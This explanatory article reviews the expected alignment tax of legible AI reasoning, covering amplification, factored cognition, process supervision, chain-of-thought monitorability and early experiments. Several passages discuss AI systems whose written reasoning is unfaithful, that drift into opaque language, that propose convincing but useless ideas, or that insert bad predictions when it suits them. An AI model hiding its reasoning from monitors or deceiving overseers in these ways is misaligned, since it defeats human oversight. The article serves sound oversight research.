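# The expected competitiveness cost of readable step-by-step reasoning in AI, and how that expectation fared

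## What does it mean to make an AI reason in readable steps, and how is the cost counted?

In AI safety, legible reasoning is reasoning carried out in steps a person can read and follow. An overseer who can follow how a system arrived at a plan has some chance of catching a bad plan before anyone acts on it. If a neural network gives only an answer, the overseer has nothing else to inspect. Until about 2023, most researchers who discussed the idea expected legible reasoning to make a system weaker or more expensive than a rival free to compute in any way. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what counts as a readable step and what counts as a cost.

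### Taxes and competition

The general term for such a cost is "alignment tax." LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for AI safety, defines it as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned (roughly, of getting it to pursue what people want from it) compared with the cost of building an unaligned one. The cost includes developer time, computation and lost performance as well as money. The tax ranges from zero, where a developer gives up nothing by choosing the safe version and has no reason to choose the other, to a maximum, where making the system safe destroys all its usefulness. The entry treats zero as the best case, but a safety technique that also makes the system better at its work has a negative tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which quotes the entry, argued for this idea in September 2024.

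In a talk that the EA Forum dates to April 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two responses to an alignment tax. One is to pay it, by persuading companies and governments to accept the extra cost or by helping them coordinate so that nobody loses by accepting it. The other is to reduce it to a level developers will accept, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that people already know how to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. A forecast that readable reasoning would be expensive was in effect a forecast that efforts to reduce the tax would fall short and somebody would have to pay it.

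How much tax is too much depends on competitiveness, meaning whether a safer system can match the performance and cost of the unconstrained systems it has to replace. Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) divides competitiveness into performance (how well the system does the relevant tasks), cost (how much it takes to build and run) and date (how soon anyone can have it). Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) divides it into training and performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Under either division, a system can be cheap to run but prohibitively expensive to train.

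### Dividing up a problem

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small subproblems, each solvable without seeing the whole problem. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on the idea, introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to work something out. If they could also hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with its own 15 minutes, and get the answers back immediately, they could clearly do more. Each copy could then have 100 assistants too, and so on.

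If this delegation continues without end, the result is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), Christiano's name for an idealised tree of people who each answer a question by delegating subquestions to others like themselves. Nobody could run it. If each person has 100 assistants, a tree with only three levels below the first person contains 1,010,101 people. At 15 minutes each, they would spend about 250,000 hours on a single question.

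Iterated amplification is a way to approximate the tree with machine learning. It alternates two moves: amplify, in which a person works with several copies of a model and so does better than the model alone, and distil, in which the model learns to reproduce what the team came up with. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, ran it as four processes in parallel:

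1. An expert, H, takes a question, writes a subquestion, gets an answer to it from the current model, X, and repeats this a fixed number of times before composing a final answer. The system records each decision H makes.
2. A second model learns from those records to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers, so that H need not handle every question in person.
3. This imitator and copies of X together answer a large number of questions.
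4. X trains on the resulting pairs of question and answer, and so learns to give directly the answers that the team reached through several exchanges.

At the start X answers at random, so it can't help H. H can still answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns from those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones that X can help with, X learns to answer the harder questions too, and the process repeats with still harder ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person who could never judge the whole job can still split it into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The person can also do very small pieces of the job, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

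In iterated amplification, the tree of subquestions exists only during training. Christiano and colleagues point out that the finished model doesn't use the tree and may solve the task in a completely different way. Its answers therefore need not contain readable steps, even though its training signal came from them.

### How a language model writes out its reasoning

The question was later tested on language models, which read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words). To produce each token, a model makes a forward pass, in which numbers representing the text so far go through the network's layers in sequence and a prediction of the next token comes out. The model adds that token to the text and makes another pass. A standard transformer, the network design behind nearly all of these models, has a fixed number of layers, so a hard question gets no more sequential computation per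 token than an easy one.

Chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes as intermediate reasoning before its answer. It lets the model do more computation in sequence than its fixed number of layers allows for a single token. A model with 60 layers that must answer with its very next token can run only 60 layers in sequence. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning first, it can run about 30,000, but any chain of computation longer than 60 layers has to pass through the written tokens, which a person can read. Computation used while answering, rather than during training, is called test-time compute. Longer reasoning uses more of it, as does having the model write several answers and keeping the best.

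The fixed depth depends on the model's design, which can change. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), part of OpenAI's Astra model is a "looped" transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes anything, and safety researchers objected that part of its reasoning would never appear as text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a proxy measure of how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing it out.

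### Three constraints in one phrase

"Legible reasoning" runs together three constraints on a system, and the cost of one says little about the cost of another.

1. The reasoning is written in text.
2. Each step is small, and a person can check it without the whole context.
3. Training rewards the steps and not the result.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share the costs of a weekend away. Ana pays 240 for the hotel, Ben 60 for fuel and Cleo 90 for food. Cleo came by train, so only Ana and Ben share the fuel. How much does Ben owe?

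A language model might write, "390 in all, so 130 each, Ben is 70 short; but one of them wasn't in the car, so shift ten across, 80." The answer is right and every word is English, which satisfies the first constraint. The text fails the second because a reader can't tell whether "shift ten across" is correct without checking who paid for what and who sat where. If the developers trained the model by comparing its final figure with the correct one, the text also fails the third, because reaching 80 through two mistakes that happened to cancel out would have earned the same reward.

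To meet the second constraint, the system would have to ask questions that make sense on their own. It could ask how much each person owes if three people share a bill of 240 (80), if three people share 90 (30), and if two people share 60 (30). It could then ask how much someone still owes if their shares come to 140 and they have already paid 60. Someone who had never heard of the weekend could check any of these answers. To meet the third constraint, the trainers would mark those small answers and the choice of questions, but not the final answer of 80.

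The third constraint is process supervision, as opposed to outcome-based training. Ought explained the difference in 2022 with examples from outside AI, such as the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. Ought gave two reasons for preferring process supervision in AI: it can work where results take decades to arrive, as in long-range policy, and it leaves no measure of results for a system to game. Ought also described systems that fall between the two, such as WebGPT, a question-answering model. It works through recognisable stages, such as writing a search query and summarising what it finds, but it learned which queries to write from ratings of its final answers.

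Ought illustrated a risk of that mixture with MuZero, a system that plays Go and chess. One of its components looks like a model of how the game unfolds, but because training tuned all the components together for winning, it may not represent the game in a form a person would recognise. Similarly, a language model might write fluent steps that reveal little about how it reached its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* therefore introduces 13 evaluations to measure how far an overseer can rely on such text.

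### The cost as a ratio

A convenient way to state the price of any of these constraints is to fix a score and compare what two systems spend to reach it:

R(s) = compute the readable system needs to reach score s ÷ compute an unconstrained system needs to reach score s

An R above 1 is a tax, and an R below 1 is a gain. As an invented example, suppose a readable system needs 1,000 units of compute per question to reach a target score of 80 per cent on a set of exam questions. If an unconstrained system needs only 100 units to reach that score, R is 10, and the readable system uses ten times as much compute. If the unconstrained system needs 10,000 units, R is 0.1, and the readable system uses a tenth as much.

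Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed nearly the same measure in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which appeared on LessWrong in January 2023. He expressed the tax as the percentage of extra compute an aligned model needs, when answering, to recover lost performance. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent, or an R of 2. His second example is a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. He puts the tax at 40 per cent, but only three of those four answers are extra, so by his own rule it should be 30. Leike thought that even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive in a commercial market, where customers can easily switch, but that a tenfold or even hundredfold cost could be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research. If such research would otherwise cost 1 per cent of what it takes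 to develop a new model, a tax of 1,000 per cent raises that to only 11 per cent.

The ratio needs a rival to divide by, and the choice of rival can change the verdict completely. Here is the same readable system, at 1,000 units per question, against three invented competitors:

| Unconstrained rival | Units it needs for 80 per cent | R |
|---|---|---|
| A much larger model that must answer at once, with no written reasoning | 10,000 | 0.1 |
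| A model that writes as much as it likes, in any form, readable or not | 800 | 1.25 |
| A model that reasons in its internal numerical states and writes only the answer | 100 | 10 |

The same system can therefore have a tenfold gain over one rival and a tenfold tax relative to another at the same time. Competitiveness concerns the systems that the safe one has to replace, so the relevant rival is the strongest one that anybody can actually build, and that changes from year to year. The target score also matters. If the rival cannot reach 80 per cent however much is spent, R is zero, and if the readable system cannot, R is infinite. In either case, the difference is one of performance rather than cost, in Kokotajlo's terms.

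The result depends just as much on which resources are counted. In the 2018 amplification experiment, Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. They used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a small network, and a hand-written program in place of the human expert. Amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question, so it used somewhat more than twice the training compute. But ordinary training used tens of millions of examples where amplification used tens of thousands, so if an expert had to supply each one, amplification would need around a thousandth of the human labour. Answering questions after training should have taken about the same computation either way, since the finished model works alone.

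A system is trained once but answers questions for as long as people use it, so its total cost depends on how many questions it answers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the readable system costs 2 million units to train and 1,000 per question, while its rival costs 1 million to train and 10,000 per question. After ten questions, the readable system has cost about 1.8 times as much as its rival. The totals are equal after roughly 111 questions, and after a million the readable system has cost about a tenth as much.

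Human labour is also needed after training if somebody is going to read the steps. Checking the four small sums in Ben's case might take two minutes, four times as long as the half minute needed to glance at a bare "80" and accept it. Having good reason to trust the bare figure would require redoing the whole calculation, and if that took five minutes, the ratio would drop from 4 to 0.4.

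## Who expected a heavy cost before 2023, and on what grounds?

Most people who argued publicly about the cost of readable reasoning before 2023 did so on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, often in comments and often while discussing whether iterated amplification would be safe. None of those discussed here estimated how many times more a readable system would cost, but they gave several quite different reasons to expect that it would cost more or would not work at all.

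### Expertise that experts cannot explain

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan became the standard example. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) retells a story in which he solves a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n. The numbers of the houses before house x add up to the same total as the numbers after it, and the task is to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction nested inside a fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for every street that has such a house. When a friend asked how he had done it, he said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and it came to mind.

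Other people can check this in small steps. The two totals match exactly when x² = n(n + 1)/2. With 288 houses and x = 204, both sides equal 41,616. The general solution comes from the continued fraction for the square root of 2, whose approximations include 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. In each of these four, the top number is 2n + 1 and the bottom number is 2x, so 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204. People who had never heard of continued fractions could also find that answer by dividing the 451 possible values of n among themselves and testing each. But they would have solved only one case of a problem that Ramanujan solved in general, and most theorems don't come with a short list of candidates to test.

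Zhu accepted that reasoning in explicit verbal steps can verify Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. He doubted that it could produce them, because as far as he knew nobody since had reasoned in Ramanujan's style. This was a problem for amplification because Christiano wanted HCH to "epistemically dominate" the systems it oversees, which means, roughly, to know whatever they know and be able to use it. If an AI proved theorems the way Ramanujan did, HCH, a tree of people explaining things to one another, might never match it. Zhu added that he might have misunderstood Christiano's condition.

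In a comment under Zhu's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover, figure out why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way. He thought the work involved could easily grow faster than linearly with the size of the computation. If understanding a computation always takes ten times as much work as running it, R, the ratio of the readable system's cost to its rival's, stays at 10 however capable the rival becomes. If the work instead equals the square of the number of steps in the computation, R is 1,000 for a computation of 1,000 steps and a million for one of a million steps. R is then highest for the most capable systems, where an overseer needs the help most.

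Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave a version of the Ramanujan argument on a podcast, quoted in *Intuition*, an essay from a series on factored cognition. Shah offered it as one more intuition against the idea that people can always split up hard problems, and said that such flashes of intuition would be the hard cases. *Intuition* makes the difficulty more general by arguing that intuition is not a special mode of thought, because people see almost none of the computation behind any of their thoughts, including the ones that let them catch a ball or picture a hammer. People differ in their "primitives," the computations their brains can run without showing the steps. A professional chess player, for example, has primitives that turn a glance at a board into an estimate of who is winning.

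Factored cognition can't split a primitive into parts, so a tree of people has to develop new primitives or use those its members already have. Developing them takes talent and long experience. *Intuition* mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours, while doubting that it is literally true. The experience has to build up in one person, so 40,000 people working 15 minutes each can't replace it, even though a tree with 100 assistants per person has a million people on its third level alone. Recruiting experts would give the tree better primitives to start with, but not a way to add many more.

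Jan Kulveit used AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, to make a related point in *Limits to Legibility* (2022). AlphaGo combines a tree search, which anyone can read as a sequence of board positions, with a neural network whose output is more like a feeling about how promising a position is. If AlphaGo had to spend much more of its computation on the search and much less on the network, it would play worse. A grandmaster who had to choose the moves that were easiest to justify would also play much worse. Kulveit was writing about how people should argue with one another and made no forecast about AI, but his argument is easy to apply to it.

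Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been among the most persistent critics of Christiano's approach. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, he wrote that words show only the surface of human thought. On this view, a system that learned to imitate human writing would lack most of what made the writers competent. If it became powerful anyway, its power would come from computation that doesn't appear in the words.

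Christiano had answered the Ramanujan argument in a 2019 discussion with Dai, saying that a careful reasoner may use an intuition because it works. If Ramanujan's hunches keep turning out to be provable, the people in the tree can rely on the next one without knowing where it comes from. They need a further explanation only if the same intuition also supports claims that nobody can check. Even then they can argue from the track record, as long as they initially considered "this process produces true statements" more likely than "this process produces true statements only where I can check."

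Dai was not satisfied. Both hypotheses predict the same track record, so the record cannot change the odds between them:

P(always true | record) ÷ P(true only where checked | record) = P(always true) ÷ P(true only where checked)

If a process seemed about equally likely to be reliable everywhere or only where people check it, any number of successful checks would leave those odds unchanged. Dai worried that the probability of the second case could be almost 50 per cent. He also pointed out that an iterated scheme relies on such judgements many times. Even at 95 per cent confidence each time, ten independent judgements would all be right only about 60 per cent of the time. Christiano asked where the 50 per cent came from, and replied that a process that is reliable only where people check it is probably not catastrophic unless it is actively trying to push the system off course.

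This exchange shifted the concern from efficiency to trust. If Christiano was right, a tree of people could use opaque expertise with fairly little extra effort, and most of that effort would go into ruling out the rare expert with bad intentions. But a tree that consults an expert who can't explain their reasoning also includes a step nobody can read.

Hubinger described another way to exploit the gap between finding an answer and recognising one. In ordinary imitative amplification, the model learns to copy what an assisted person would say, while in an approval-based variant, the assisted person rates what the model says. If people are much better at recognising good ideas than at having them, the model could propose the continued fraction and people could check it. But the model could also learn to propose ideas that sound convincing but are useless, so Hubinger thought this variant might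 be more or less competitive than the original.

### Small pieces that may not add up

Yudkowsky had raised a different objection in 2018. His *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies, begins with the tree as Christiano had described it to him, before training compresses it into a single model. Each worker lives for one day and passes messages to other workers by phone number, and nobody knows the whole picture. The limit was one day because nobody could collect enough training examples if each worker needed a month.

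Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy," after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols. He thought that workers who wake up knowing only arithmetic and can master algebra by the end of the day could not invent Hessian-free optimisation, however many of them there were.

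Hessian-free optimisation is a method of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes in every direction. The full table of those changes, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million adjustable numbers, so the method gets what it needs without writing the table out. Yudkowsky chose it because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough to use in a design. A worker can think of an ordinary second derivative as acceleration, but someone who doesn't understand calculus can't do much with Hessian-free optimisation and is very unlikely to invent a metaphor for it.

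He saw two possible outcomes. The workers might fail, since he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each would ever invent fire or the wheel. Or they might succeed by blindly carrying out the steps of a program that was itself an advanced AI. In that case their good intentions would have no effect on the system, because none of them would understand what it was doing. Someone could read every message and still not know either.

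Yudkowsky also argued that running a system for longer can't take it past its own limits. If a network's Go moves improve as it runs, but only up to a point, a second network could be trained to produce in one step what the first produces after 100 rounds. Running the second network for another 200 rounds would still leave it stuck at the same point. AlphaGo avoids this because the rules of Go determine who has won. A tree of people has no such outside check and must rely on its members' opinions. Christiano conceded that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expected that even people with only a short time each would eventually converge on good enough answers, but this leaves open how much work that would take.

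He also thought the disagreement was about whether people can decompose cognitive work, and that experiments on simple tasks could settle it. Later attempts at such experiments are the best evidence on this question. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought amplification could do things that looked even harder to him.

In his 2022 post *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment*, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth drew on ordinary life to argue against decomposition. Splitting a hard problem into parts that people can solve separately is itself hard, and he thought people are generally bad at it. Large organisations have strong incentives to do it well, yet they still have great trouble coordinating. Shared goals don't help if nobody knows where to divide the problem, so it isn't enough for a supporter of HCH to answer that its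 members, unlike a company's employees, are copies with the same goals.

Hubinger's 2020 assessment of amplification was more balanced. He judged its performance competitiveness by what HCH, a tree of people consulting one another, could do. Amplification won't be competitive if important tasks require flashes of insight that such a tree can't reproduce. It should be competitive if a person can always break a task they can't do into easier ones. Only the people who provide the training data have to be good at this.

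Hubinger was mildly optimistic about training competitiveness and did not forecast a heavy cost. He thought that imitating human language, with techniques for learning more from each example, would probably be competitive for highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making. He didn't expect it to be competitive for fine motor control, so the cost would depend on how much of the economic value of advanced AI lay in cognitive work. If most of it did, the approach would be competitive enough.

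### Machine learning's record of abandoning structure

Critics who thought that people could in principle decompose any task still had reason to expect a competitiveness cost, because systems that learn everything at once have often outperformed systems built from parts that their designers understand.

Ought favoured process supervision, but in April 2022 it set out this argument against its own position. It wrote of the "bitter lesson of outcomes winning," taking the words "bitter lesson" from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who had argued in 2019 that general methods using more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. Researchers in computer vision and language processing first used more structured systems, then replaced them with networks trained end to end, where training adjusts every part to improve a single measure of success. Ought added that the structured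 systems in those fields were much worse and that nobody knew how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks.

The reasoning behind this is simple. Suppose that developers measure a system by some score J. The best score available when they may adjust everything can't be lower than the best score available when each part has to keep a meaning a person would recognise:

max J (any settings) ≥ max J (settings in which each part keeps its meaning)

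One of Ought's examples was a search engine. Its designers could split the judgment of a result into separate questions, such as whether it is trustworthy or whether its author is an expert, and train a model for each. They could also ignore such questions and tune the whole engine until users rate its results highly. If they start with the first design and then tune it for ratings, the part that estimated expertise will drift towards whatever raises the ratings. According to Ought, designers can almost always improve any one metric this way, but they soon lose the ability to interpret the parts separately.

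The inequality doesn't show how large the gap is. It also depends on developers having enough data on J and on training finding the better settings. Ought thought that habit played a part too, because DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes and preferred it in their research even where it worked worse. Ought concluded that nobody yet knew which tasks would favour process-based systems and which would favour outcome-based ones. It hoped that process-based systems might stay process-based once established, because one part could reject changes that made another part less understandable.

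Ivan Vendrov, in a comment under that post, didn't believe this last argument. He asked why the people maintaining a system would add such a rule when any real deployment would put them under strong pressure to optimise end to end for the outcome. David Schneider-Joseph answered that a system optimised only for its outcome may misbehave in conditions unlike its training, which would worry its maintainers even if they didn't care about catastrophic risk.

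Vendrov saw another way for process-based systems to win. A company building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or it could connect a general vision network to a general movement network. In an invented example, a vision network that costs $10 million to train and serves a thousand products costs each of them $10,000, while a company that trains its own network from scratch pays the full cost. Vendrov thought this advantage would hold as long as training costs more than running the finished system. This argument supports understandable boundaries between large parts, but each network could still be completely opaque inside.

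Dai had made a more fundamental version of the argument in March 2019. If an overseer has to understand everything the model does, and training changes the model a little at a time, then the overseer is in effect programming it by hand, by nudging it from a random starting point towards a design they understand. From this Dai derived a ranking:

1. Programming by nudging is a highly constrained form of programming, so it is unlikely to compete with AI systems that write programs in any way they like.
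2. Writing programs that way presumably doesn't compete with unconstrained machine learning either, or people would be using it as the standard of comparison.
3. Amplification is therefore unlikely to compete with machine learning in general.

He offered this as a question and asked others to explain what was wrong with the analogy. Christiano answered that the overseer only has to know the facts the model knows, not understand everything it does. Linear regression, which fits a straight line or flat surface to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, yet running it is much easier than choosing the numbers by hand. If that holds for large networks, step 1 fails, because the overseer can leave most of the work to training. But linear regression is about the easiest case there is, so the example gives little reason to think that knowing what a large network knows would also be much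 easier than doing what it does.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, contains a similar objection to his own side. One strategy in the report is to have AI help people understand the world well enough to keep up with what a trained model has learned. The counterexample is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, may be more efficient than science. It could find a way to make good predictions that people could rediscover and explain only with far more effort. But the report looked for any plausible case in which a strategy would fail, so the counterexample shows that the researchers couldn't rule out a heavy cost, not how likely they thought it was.

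### Decisions that are harder to justify than to make

By the summer of 2022, researchers could ask about this cost in language models that wrote out their reasoning. Tamera Lanham's *Externalized reasoning oversight*, published that August, proposed making a model think out loud and using what it wrote to catch deception or attempts to gain power. Lanham knew that prompting models to work step by step had improved their results on reasoning problems, and she wanted her models to be reasonably competitive with mainstream ones.

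The hard part was making sure that the written reasoning was the reasoning the model actually used. Lanham suggested, among other things, giving the model fewer layers, so that it could do less work in a single forward pass and would depend more on its own text. She hoped that the gain from writing out more steps would make up for the lost depth, and said that if it didn't, this approach alone wouldn't be competitive.

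Tao Lin replied in a comment that such models suffer from a "legibility penalty," because many decisions are easier to make than to justify or explain. An editor might see in one second that a paragraph has to go but need five minutes to say why. Lin considered this a significant barrier to competitiveness, except in particularly legible fields such as mathematical proof and programming. He noted that finding a proof also takes knowledge that nobody can articulate, but other people can trust the proof regardless of where it came from.

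He had two further concerns about how the models learn. The first was that ordinary training rewards a model for producing the steps a single person would write, so the model might not combine what it knows about two distant subjects. Another commenter disagreed, since models also learn from conversations, and someone could ask for a debate between an economist and a historian. One reply was that the model would combine their knowledge only as well as two such people would, and that people aren't very good at it.

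The other concern was that training a model on whether its conclusions are correct would make its reasoning drift away from ordinary language. Lin expected this because the model would do better by packing more information into each token than people do, and by using concepts that people don't normally express. Developers could penalise text that departs statistically from human writing, but he thought that this might preserve only the appearance of human reasoning. A model that stays readable would therefore be somewhat less efficient than a rival without that constraint.

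The commenter who had defended debates between economists and historians agreed with Lin about the penalty. They wrote that adding understandable components such as chain of thought could always produce slightly better results at the frontier, as earlier structured methods had done, but that a bigger end-to-end model would win in the long run. Of the pre-2023 statements considered here, this is the most direct prediction that written reasoning will lose. The commenter thought that an AI controlling a nuclear fusion reactor would suffer a huge penalty if it had to explain itself in natural language. They still found hope in Lin's exception, because success in the legible fields might be enough to transform the economy, much of which already runs on text and remote work.

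### Why supporters thought they could afford it

Supporters of amplification proposed handling the size of the tree by doing most of the computation during training. In the 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky reports that Christiano used AlphaGo as a model. AlphaGo searches ahead from a position, trains its network to predict the result without searching, and then searches again with the better network. Each round gains some of the benefit of a deeper search without all of the computation. Training a model on the results of split-up questions saves computation in a similar way. Suppose, with invented figures, that splitting up one question takes 10,000 units of computation and that developers do it for a million training questions. If the finished model then answers a billion questions, the splitting adds only 10 units per answer.

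The saving reduces legibility, because the finished model answers without the tree. Hubinger noted that a model could become stronger than the assisted person it learned from if it found a much more compact way of doing the same work. He thought such compression was necessary for amplification to be training competitive. The readable steps would serve as training data, but an overseer who wanted to know how the finished model reached a particular answer would have to look inside it with other tools.

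Ought's main hope rested on tasks whose results take decades to arrive, such as predicting the long-term consequences of a vaccine. On these tasks, a rival that has to learn from results may never reach the target score, which would make R zero. Ought also expected people to switch to process supervision for the most important uses if early advanced systems caused trouble. It did not claim that process supervision would win on short tasks with plenty of feedback.

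AI safety via debate, a scheme in which two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, also offered a mathematical reason for optimism. Hubinger cites a proof by Beth Barnes and Christiano that applies when the debaters are arbitrarily strong and each can question earlier copies of the other. Under those conditions, a judge who can do only a modest amount of work (polynomial time) can reach the right answer to any problem in NEXP. That class contains every problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time, including some far harder than any the judge could solve alone. Hubinger called this a strong theoretical argument for debate's performance competitiveness. He also warned that no real model is arbitrarily strong, and the theorem does not show what it would take to train debaters that are strong enough.

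### How much cost was tolerable

The large numbers in the 2018 exchange concern imitating people faithfully, not the performance penalty of readable reasoning. Amplification needs a model that can do this imitation, and Yudkowsky feared that any AI clever enough to do it might insert bad predictions when that suited its purposes. Christiano had once suggested a possible approach, which was to train a million different predictors in the hope that at least one would be honest. Developers would compare the predictions, test them against real people where they disagreed, and discard the predictors that were wrong. Yudkowsky took this to mean a millionfold performance penalty.

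He said he would want a slowdown of more like 20 to 1, because he didn't think a safe project could have a millionfold advantage over its competitors. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and said he thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed." By then, Christiano had also become pessimistic about using a large set of predictors. The million-to-one figure is the slowdown from training many predictors, and the 20-to-1 and tenfold figures are about how large a slowdown of that sort a project could survive. None of the three is an estimate of how much legibility would slow a project down.

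If a tenfold cost was already nearly hopeless, a critic needed to show only a moderate cost to conclude that amplification would lose. This helps to explain why the arguments about legibility seemed so important. Leike was later much more relaxed, and thought a tenfold cost could be acceptable for alignment research. Christiano worried far less about labour than about computation. He said that needing a million people wouldn't be a dealbreaker, although he didn't expect to need them.

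Yudkowsky's one other figure was an estimate that the difficulties peculiar to building a safe system would very plausibly add two years to its development. In Kokotajlo's terms, that is a cost in date. But the estimate covers alignment difficulties as a whole, and Yudkowsky's example was the difficulty of ensuring that a program does what its users asked for and nothing else.

### How firm the predictions were

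The statements differ a great deal in strength, and in which constraint they concern.

| Who | What they expected to be costly | How explicit and how strong |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2018 | Small steps by workers without context | Explicit and very strong, but mostly a prediction of failure or danger, not of a price |
| Zhu, 2019 | Reproducing expert intuition in verbal steps | Explicit doubt, with a warning that he might have misread the requirement |
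| Dai, 2019 | An overseer who understands the whole model | Explicit and strong, but conditional on an analogy he asked others to correct |
| Hubinger, 2020 | Tasks that people can't decompose | Conditional, and mildly favourable for cognitive work |
| Ought, 2022 | Keeping the parts of a system meaningful | Explicit about the trend, undecided about the result |
| Vendrov, 2022 | Resisting pressure to optimise for outcomes | Explicit about the pressure, with a route by which modular systems could win |
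| Lin, 2022 | Written reasoning that is faithful and human-like | Explicit and fairly strong, with exceptions for mathematics and programming |

Yudkowsky and Dai expected a heavy cost, and Yudkowsky doubted that any amount of computation would make the scheme both capable and safe. Hubinger was less pessimistic and thought amplification might well be competitive where it mattered most. Ought was building its products on the bet that the cost would not be heavy. Zhu and Shah raised a difficulty without saying how often it would come up. This evidence comes from about a dozen writers on two linked websites, so it shows what safety researchers who argued in public expected, not what the field of machine learning as a whole did.

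Most of them were also discussing something more demanding than written text. The arguments about Ramanujan, one-day workers and manual programming concern steps small enough for a person to check without the whole context, or an overseer who can follow everything. Ought was concerned with training that rewards the steps and not the result. Only the discussion under Lanham's post was directly about a language model that writes out its reasoning as it goes. Even there, the penalty Lin described applied to a model whose written reasoning had to be its real reasoning and stay in recognisably human language, not to one that could write whatever helped it reach the right answer.

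## What happened when reasoning was split into small readable pieces?

Most of the pessimism before 2023 was about factored cognition. Christiano had hoped experiments on simple tasks would settle the dispute, and the first experiments used people.

### People who see one piece each

In Ought's relay programming trials, programmers took ten-minute turns working on a problem and left notes for the next person. Some later programmers spent their turns tidying the notes and writing down clear next steps. Some problems seemed too hard to solve in such short turns.

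Simple arithmetic suggests why. If a turn lasts T minutes and a worker spends h of them reading and writing notes, the relay needs this many times the labour of one person who works straight through:

R = T ÷ (T − h)

If workers spend four minutes of each ten-minute turn on notes, R is about 1.7. If they spend eight, R is 5. If a problem takes ten minutes just to understand, no number of workers will finish it. Longer turns or better notes would help, but h grows with the difficulty of the problem.

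Ought (2020) ran a more controlled test in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Owain_Evans, introducing it on LessWrong, said the goal was to learn whether amplification, debate and related schemes were viable. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and short quotes, and a different expert picked quotes to rebut them. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

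The analysis covered 49 arguments, about half of them for true claims. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Ought then looked for the scoring rule that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of accepted claims true. Under the best rule for each format, accuracy was 55 per cent with the claim alone, 65 per cent with quotes added, and 69 per cent with both subclaims and quotes. In that last format, the judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones.

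This is weak evidence that splitting works. Ought fitted the rules to the same arguments afterwards, and accuracy fell back to 55 per cent under other rules. It was unclear from the data whether subclaims helped at all, but they did add work. The fullest format took 1,552 judgments, compared with 344 for quotes alone.

One of the failures shows what a small piece can lose. A false claim held that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats." Other remarks scattered through the review showed that they were adults, one of them a college graduate, but no quote of 200 characters could establish it. Ought described the pattern with two probabilities:

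P(claim | quote) > 0.6, but P(claim | quote and whole review) < 0.1

A whole review might be 5,000 characters long, which one person can read in a few minutes. The split version used about 32 judgments per claim and still got nearly a third of the claims wrong.

### The first attempts with language models

OpenAI tried the idea on novels in 2021. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections, then to summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge each small summary without reading the book. Readers who knew the book gave the final summary 6 out of 7, about the average for human-written ones, only 5 per cent of the time, and 5 out of 7 another 15 per cent. GPT-3 could take in only a few pages at once, so splitting the novel put the system at no disadvantage, because no rival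 model could read it whole.

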